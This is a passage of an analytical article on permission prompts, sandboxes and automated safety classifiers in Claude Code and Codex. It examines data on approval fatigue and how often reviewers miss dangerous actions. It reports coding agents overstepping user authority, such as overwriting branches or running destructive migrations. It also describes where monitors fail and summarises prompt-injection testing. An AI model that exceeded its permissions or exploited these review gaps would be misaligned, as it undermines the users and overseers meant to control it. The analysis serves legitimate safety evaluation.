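A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so the product can run the command without first checking whether it is safe. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both limits on each command and on any programs it starts.

In the example, the migration program starts without a prompt, but the sandbox blocks its connection to the live database unless the developer has already approved that address. Claude Code then prompts the developer to allow or deny the connection. This prompt is more useful than the one in manual mode because it concerns the connection that would cause the damage.

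Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a developer who would have seen 50 prompts in a day would see eight. Anthropic does not explain how it measured the reduction, and the figure may not hold for companies whose work needs more outside connections. The figure also does not measure whether the sandbox prevented harm.

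Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability. A sandboxed command can also still delete the project's own files. Codex uses a sandbox by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Aider, another coding agent, had none when Wang and colleagues surveyed it.

### Automated review in Claude Code

The design of auto mode has changed since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described it in March 2026, but an action still goes through the same basic steps:

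1. Claude Code applies the developer's own rules. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, including `Bash(python:*)`, and restores them when the developer leaves auto mode. Narrow rules stay in force.
2. Tools on a fixed safe list, such as file reading and text search, run freely because they can't change anything. So do most edits inside the project, which the developer can inspect through version control. Sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
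3. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This removes most false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

In the example, the broad Python rule no longer applies, so the command goes to the classifier. The classifier checks both the command and the program it runs, which Claude wrote. By default it blocks changes to production databases, so it will probably stop the migration if it recognises the address as the live database's.

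The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's stored instructions and most of Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns Claude about suspicious text.

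Withholding Claude's messages and the tool results from the classifier makes some decisions harder. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's identifier or invented it. Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs and found that adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

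The classifier interprets the user's permission narrowly. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise Claude to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block usually has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history Claude would overwrite. One approval normally covers one action. The user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", but Claude Code may lose that limit when it compresses a long session, so a deny rule is more reliable.

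When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses until the user approves the pending action.

In the March design, reaching either limit ended the run if no user was present. Claude now skips the blocked action and keeps working, so one blocked command doesn't have to waste the rest of an overnight run. But a stopped run was a clear sign that something had gone wrong, and without it the developer may find out only by reading the results.

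### Automated review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It keeps the sandbox, and a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. The migration program would therefore start without review, but the second agent would review Codex's request to connect to the live database.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from an internal deployment. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asks the user about the other three. The user gets three interruptions instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI reports a roughly 200-fold reduction overall. The ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings, and they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

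Codex's reviewer receives more context than Claude Code's classifier, including tool results and the messages Codex shows the user. It can occasionally make its own read-only checks. The extra context could help it decide whether a connection is appropriate, but it also exposes the reviewer to more text from outside sources.

The two products also set different limits on denials. In the version OpenAI documented in May, Codex ended the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code has a limit of twenty blocks, which can build up slowly over a long session. If a reviewer denied every tenth request, Claude Code would reach that limit after 200 reviews. Codex would never reach its own because the denials would be too spread out, with only five in any 50 reviews.

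### Bypass mode

With Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, the migration program runs immediately, without review by a person or classifier. Unless the developer has isolated the program, nothing stops it from reaching the live database.

In bypass mode, deny rules still apply, as do rules that explicitly require a prompt. Claude Code also asks before it runs certain delete commands aimed at critical locations, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command and lets Claude continue. Anthropic later added an option to remove the delete prompt too, intended for isolated environments whose contents the user doesn't mind losing.

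Anthropic tells users to reserve bypass mode for isolated environments. Inside a container with no internet access, the migration program couldn't reach the live database, so running it without approval would do little harm, but doing so on a developer's laptop could be disastrous. Before their first interactive session in bypass mode, users see a warning dialog where they can accept responsibility for what the agent does. Once they accept, it normally doesn't appear in later sessions.

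An agent with very little freedom can also avoid interrupting its user. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses any action that would otherwise cause a prompt. The Python command would run only if the developer had approved it in advance. Claude can't use its question tool in this mode either, so the user gets no clarifying questions.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. It aimed the mode mainly at people who would otherwise bypass permissions, and conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

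On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Anthropic justified the change with tests in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch. By September, Anthropic's documentation no longer required isolation for auto mode and described a sandbox or container as additional protection.

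In late September, Anthropic then extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider; Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* dates the change to 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

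In late November, interactive Claude Code sessions still started in auto mode by default. Manual mode was the default for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for scripted runs, in which Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval.

Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, so many users now have a model that asks fewer of them, though they didn't choose this. Anthropic has also made it easy to switch from manual mode to auto mode. When Claude asks to run a shell command, the prompt can include an option to approve the command and make the switch for the session.

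### Defaults and warnings compared

The word "auto" means different things in Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, it means a classifier reviews actions. In Codex's Auto preset, the agent works freely inside a sandbox but asks the user when it needs to leave, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The table uses Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 and OpenAI's from mid-2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
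|---|---|---|
| Usual starting setting | Auto mode, for interactive sessions | Auto preset in folders under version control; read-only recommended elsewhere |
| Runs without review | Reads, most project edits and commands that match narrow allow rules | Reads, edits and commands inside the sandbox |
| Who reviews other actions | A classifier | The user, unless Auto-review is on |
| Network access for commands | The classifier reviews it | Off until the user allows it |
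| Name of the bypass option | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |
| Warning about bypass | Use only in isolated environments | "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended" |

Both vendors put "dangerously" in the full name of the option, but OpenAI's short alias makes the risk sound appealing. Microsoft's closest setting in VS Code has a more neutral name, Bypass Approvals.

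OpenAI also reduced the role of manual approval in August. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* describes a new option, `--approve-for-me`, that hands approval decisions to Auto-review for a session without changing the user's stored settings. On 20 August, six days after Anthropic changed its default, OpenAI retired its `untrusted` policy. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), Codex under that policy prompted the user about every command that could change something, even when the sandbox already limited it. Many of those prompts were probably redundant. Codex's documentation also describes a read-only setting in which Codex prompts the user before edits and commands, and Codex may start in this setting until the user marks the folder as trusted.

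## How often do users switch approval off?

Many people had turned approval off before vendors changed their defaults. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, and Claude Code asked before most actions by default, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

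### Experience and oversight in Claude Code

Anthropic interprets the rise as trust building gradually. On this view, new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruption rates give this some support, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls that increase slight.

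The interruption rate also doesn't show that people watch the sessions they auto-approve. Suppose experienced users interrupt 15% of turns when they approve actions by hand, and never interrupt when they don't. If 40% of their turns fall in auto-approved sessions, their overall rate is 0.6 × 15%, or 9%, which matches Anthropic's figure. Some of the added interruptions may replace refusals. A user who sees a permission prompt can say no and explain why, but without prompts the user has to interrupt.

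Users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The study's experience figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session and all 20 auto-approvers stay, the auto-approve share rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed a setting. The real increase probably reflects both this effect and people changing their habits, and the published comparison can't separate the two.

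Users who turned approval off usually still left Claude alone only briefly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly stable. Only the longest turn in a thousand had grown to over 45 minutes. Anthropic suggests that it then shortened somewhat because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

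Across 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, a different pattern from that of permission prompts. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

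Anthropic found less human involvement in complex work when it looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One explanation is that approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

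### Allow rules and bypass mode

By June 2026, Anthropic had data on the settings people used to avoid prompts. The table sets these figures beside the February ones.

| Measure | Result | Share of what | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve, February study | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Sessions | Whether the user was watching |
| Has written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users | How often the rule applies |
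| Has used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users | Which of the two, and how often |
| Starts in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions | Whether the agent was in an isolated environment |

Many users had very broad allow rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half had a rule that let practically anything through, and hardly anyone had written only narrow rules. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of active users had a very broad one.

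The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Part of that growth is automatic, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. A developer who wrote one in January and never needed it again still counts in June. The 62% figure has a similar problem, since it counts a single click on "don't ask again" the same as months of bypass mode.

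The 25% figure counts sessions, so it gives more weight to heavy users. Suppose 10 developers each run 30 sessions a week, always in bypass mode, and 90 others each run 10 sessions with prompts on. Then 25% of the 1,200 sessions start in bypass mode, though only 10% of the developers use it. Some bypass-mode sessions may run in isolated containers, as Anthropic recommends.

Adding the percentages would count many people more than once. All three June figures would include a developer who has written a Python rule, once clicked "don't ask again" and now starts every session in bypass mode.

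The drop from 40% in February to 25% in June doesn't necessarily mean that use of auto-approve fell, because the 40% describes very experienced users and the 25% covers everyone's sessions. Auto mode also arrived between the two dates, and Anthropic didn't publish auto mode's share of sessions with the June figures. A count made after the default changed in August would be even harder to compare, because users could stop seeing most permission prompts without changing a setting.

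Anthropic published the June data in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a reason to choose figures that made manual approval look ineffective. The settings are still better evidence of what users do than users' own accounts.

### What developers say they do

Settings don't show why people turn prompts off. To find out, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about it.

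Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people chose more than one answer. The same person may skim a request to read a file but study a request to delete one, and 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike. Another said that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee, given three hours to deliver a piece of work, would test the code and ship it without reading it.

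These answers depend on how the survey worded the question. Although only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 47.7%. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so the sample may contain unusually many people with strong opinions about permissions. More than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil.

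The survey suggests that users can turn off prompts and still supervise an agent. Of the respondents, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, so at least 9% must do both, presumably on different tasks. The survey also found that 22.4% refuse blanket permission altogether, a group that is easy to overlook when reading Anthropic's figures on bypass mode.

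### Codex users and independent logs

Other vendors have published much less about permission settings. Inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, the same kind of rule Anthropic found among its customers. They also report that frustration with prompts pushes users to Full Access, Codex's unrestricted mode, but they don't say how many users switch.

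In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how many Codex agents people inside and outside OpenAI ran at once, and for how long. In one week of June 2026, roughly two thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once, while 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more at once. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, or three agents working around the clock.

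How long agents run is a poor substitute for data on permission settings. Nobody could approve every action of three agents day and night, but those employees may still have kept some checks on, since the sandbox and Auto-review also spare them most prompts.

Researchers outside the vendors have to work from session logs, which also contain more information about running time and interruptions than about approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish, about 69% of which came from Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted almost an hour, somewhat longer than in Anthropic's data. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's rate for beginners, even though the users in this dataset were early adopters.

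The same developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did this about ten times as often as they interrupted it. In this group, oversight mostly took place between turns, after the agent's commands had run.

Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more than twice as often on hard tasks, because a rate can more than double and still be low.

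Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from companies, found that the median turn lasted about a minute and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. Jellyfish rounds up to whole minutes, so it can't record a turn shorter than one minute, and its median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The longest turns include time when the agent was idle. One agent was counted as running for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

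In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Much of that difference arises because Jellyfish Research defines a turn as a stretch of agent work between two human inputs. A person who types for one minute is active half the time if the agent works for one minute, but only about 1% of the time if it works for 90, whether or not they watch the screen while it works.

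### Trust, fatigue, new users or a poor default

Some users have good reason to trust the agent more than they used to. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the Salerno survey, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. But Anthropic's staff aren't typical users, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Trust in Claude Code also can't easily explain why people with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved a fifth of their sessions, unless they had learned to trust agents by using other ones.

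Fatigue and trust should lead to different settings. A developer who has seen Claude run the tests reliably can allow `npm test` and keep the other prompts, while one who is tired of clicking will want a rule that stops the prompts. The popularity of Python and Node rules fits fatigue better, but trust could also explain it. Someone who trusts Claude to write and run small scripts has no convenient narrow rule to choose, because each script has a different name. Willison has doubts about automated review but agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

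Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval shouldn't count as a lasting preference. A product that learns from past approvals may treat hurried clicks as considered decisions, and then approve the next action on the user's behalf.

New users probably make the trend look weaker than it is. Claude Code's user base doubled within weeks at the start of 2026, and weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January and June, according to Johnston and colleagues. Beginners auto-approve less and have had less time to write allow rules, so a large influx should lower the averages. If Claude Code was still growing quickly in the spring, the averages probably understate how much allow rules spread among existing users.

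A poor default explains the most, partly because it also causes much of the fatigue. Manual mode asked about harmless and dangerous commands alike. Before auto mode, the only alternatives Anthropic named were its high-maintenance sandbox and bypass mode, so people who wanted fewer prompts but some protection had few options. Many developers seem to be in this position. In the survey, 82.2% said they would grant permission more readily in an isolated environment, and 81.3% said they would if the agent's access had clear limits.

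OpenAI's experience with Auto-review supports the same conclusion. About a week after its release, most Codex Desktop usage inside OpenAI, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), already ran under it. Employees evidently accepted a check that seldom interrupted them, although their employer may have encouraged them to switch.

Anthropic's change of default in August offers another test. It would prove little if few users returned to manual mode, because many people never change a default. The behavior of bypass mode users is more informative, because they chose that mode deliberately and Anthropic left existing choices in place. If they move to auto mode when offered it, most of them were probably avoiding interruptions. If a quarter of sessions still start in bypass mode a year later, many users either work in containers where they don't need the check or don't want any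 check.

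## Do human approvals stop dangerous actions?

A developer who turns off permission prompts loses little protection if they would have approved every action anyway. Approval rates suggest that many would have. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts are for actions the user wouldn't want. A perfectly attentive user would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97%. Someone who refused 30 prompts at random would have the same approval rate but would stop, on average, only about one of the unwanted actions.

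The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous too. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Some users had also moved to auto mode by August, so a different mix of people was answering the prompts.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no to Claude, though they often reject a plan just to ask for changes. Neither rate measures how many dangerous actions people stop. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

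### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

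The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline comes from that difference between testers. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

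The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer who sees a command that would run on their employer's live database has more at stake and knows more about what the command would do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects.

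Other features of the experiment should have made the testers' job easier. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real mistakes can be subtler, like a migration program that contains the wrong database address. The lack of stakes probably matters most, so developers working on their own code would likely catch more than the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands. But to match the classifier, those developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

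Anthropic published the experiment to justify changing its default. Its announcement gives no examples of the commands and doesn't report how many harmless ones the testers refused or the classifier blocked during the study. The second omission matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

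At that level or above, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may not flag both modes equally often. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags all 63 in each mode that involve serious unrequested harm. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions run longer between interruptions, so they could well contain more for the pipeline to flag.

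Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Developers who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the work most likely to damage a production system. The gap also appeared at lower severity levels, so this probably doesn't explain all of it. But the comparison is still much weaker evidence than the experiment, where people and the classifier judged the same commands.

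### Why people approve dangerous commands

Habituation means responding less to something that happens repeatedly without consequence. A developer who approves 50 harmless commands learns that approving is safe, and the fifty-first prompt looks much like the others. Salerno and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both compare this to how people respond to computer security warnings. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them. This figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's approval rate, though, because it doesn't show how many of the warnings concerned a real threat.

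If users' attention is limited, adding prompts could eventually make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulation to model this as an inverted U, in which more review helps up to a point and then hurts as the reviewer tires. The paper leaves a study of real reviewers to future work, but Anthropic's experiment offers some support for the predicted decline.

Even a fresh reader may not learn enough from a prompt, as in the session migration example. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effects clear. One such prompt was for the routine-looking `python3 setup.py`. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report the accidents a prompt prevented.

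Sometimes the information a user needs to judge an action is in the agent's other actions. Reading a password file may be harmless until the agent publishes another file that contains the password. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a user who sees one step at a time may be unable to tell whether that step is safe. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them.

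People who put more effort into checking an agent's work can still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others.

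Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approve some type of action without close review.

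Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. The answers are self-reported, and the survey may underrepresent hurried users because the researchers discarded many responses that people had completed too quickly.

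Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. They may be more cautious people, but a diff also gives them something concrete to check, which a short command often doesn't.

### Plain-language prompts and standing rules

People refuse more often when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

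Yan compared three designs:

| Design | How it worked | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The participant decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | A model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | The participant set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

With per-action approval, participants blocked 59.6% of overreach, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The prompts were clearer, there were only 18 of them, and overreach was common enough that participants had reason to look for it. But the actions in Yan's study were also much milder. In this group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even though they hadn't requested it.

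In the automated design, the model referred every overreach action to the participant, and participants approved 46% of them. Even a reviewer that catches every problem offers limited protection if people then approve many of the actions it flags. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't lead people to refuse more often: the refusal rate was 59.6% with 18 prompts and 53.9% with 10. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that a modest cut in prompts restores attention.

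Standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval after statistical adjustment. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was about to act and protected participants only if they then refused. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked.

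Participants most clearly missed a chance to prevent overreach when they set rules for private information. Every action of this type was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping anything the user needed, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. It was reasonable for the others to leave these actions possible, because they couldn't know what would come up that day. Yet participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do.

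Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, which could have biased the comparison, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 participants from the original assignment. The gap between standing rules and automated review is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control, so those who were less protected evidently didn't feel less protected.

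The study is less informative about developers, who can write much narrower rules than "ask before deleting something". A rule that always blocks a forced upload to the main branch doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when Claude tries one.

### How much automated review misses

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it tested the mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached during employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40.

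False alarms can outnumber correct blocks even at that low rate. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier stops about eight of them and also blocks about 40 harmless ones. If every block produced a permission prompt, most prompts would be false alarms, and users might go back to approving them without reading. Auto mode avoids much of this problem because Claude usually responds to a block by finding another way to do the task.

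In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but inferred more permission than the user's instructions gave. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't clearly agreed to let Claude overwrite the branch's history. A clarifying question would settle the matter, but auto mode discourages Claude from asking one.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which suggests the improvement wasn't limited to known cases.

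Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to try to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier. Automated review made a bigger difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer after the test.

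Researchers independent of Anthropic have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk vague. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because Claude can edit project files without review. Such edits made up 36.8% of all actions. Even among actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and stopped 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

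These rates are for deliberately difficult requests, not ordinary work. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which introduces another test of agents' actions, points out that the 31.9% is especially hard to interpret, because holding back may be the right decision when it is unclear what the user authorised. Ji and colleagues also ran their test in the spring, before Anthropic's improvements.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a harmless-looking command triggers harmful code already in the project. In one, the user asks the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Across 102 such tasks, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% without any approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

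That test used another company's model as the classifier, ran each task only once, and used different software around the agent for the runs without approval. The researchers were also promoting their own system, Caper, which runs a command in a disposable copy of the project and checks the effects before keeping them. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, the share of the 102 tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%. The agent and the reviewing model stayed the same, so the gain came from checking what the command did.

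| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions beyond the user's authority, on vague requests | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research with Anthropic, August | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |

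The classifier does well when the danger is visible in the command and badly when it depends on hidden code or on what the user meant. Wang and colleagues consider people indispensable for judging intent, and add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a reviewing model too. But they concede that constant prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". Users who approve prompts without reading them are unlikely to notice when an action isn't what they intended.

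Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That review helps only if they read the code that a command runs, because a developer who sees only `make migrate` has no more information than the classifier did.

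## When does it pay a vendor to ask less than users want?

If people catch few dangerous actions, many permission prompts cost more than they are worth. A simple rule shows where the line falls. Let p be the chance that an action will cause harm, q the chance that asking prevents the harm, L the size of the loss and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when:

p × q × L > c

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead if it was high, and asked if it was in between. The cut-offs depended on how bad it would be to guess wrong or to ask needlessly, and users could adjust them.

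In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model make this calculation. The model estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and asks only if the result is positive. One of their tests mixes guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. An agent that asks whenever its confidence drops below a set level ignores that difference in stakes. Across all their tests, their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

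An agent also asks later when asking costs more. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer itself before asking a person. It asks at once when submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when the cost is 8, and after six when the cost is 60. When the agent asks therefore depends on whose costs its designer counts.

### Three thresholds for the same question

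Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, asking first always prevents the harm, and an interruption costs the user $2, or about a minute of a developer's time at $120 an hour. The user wants to be asked whenever the possible loss is more than $400 ($2 ÷ 0.005).

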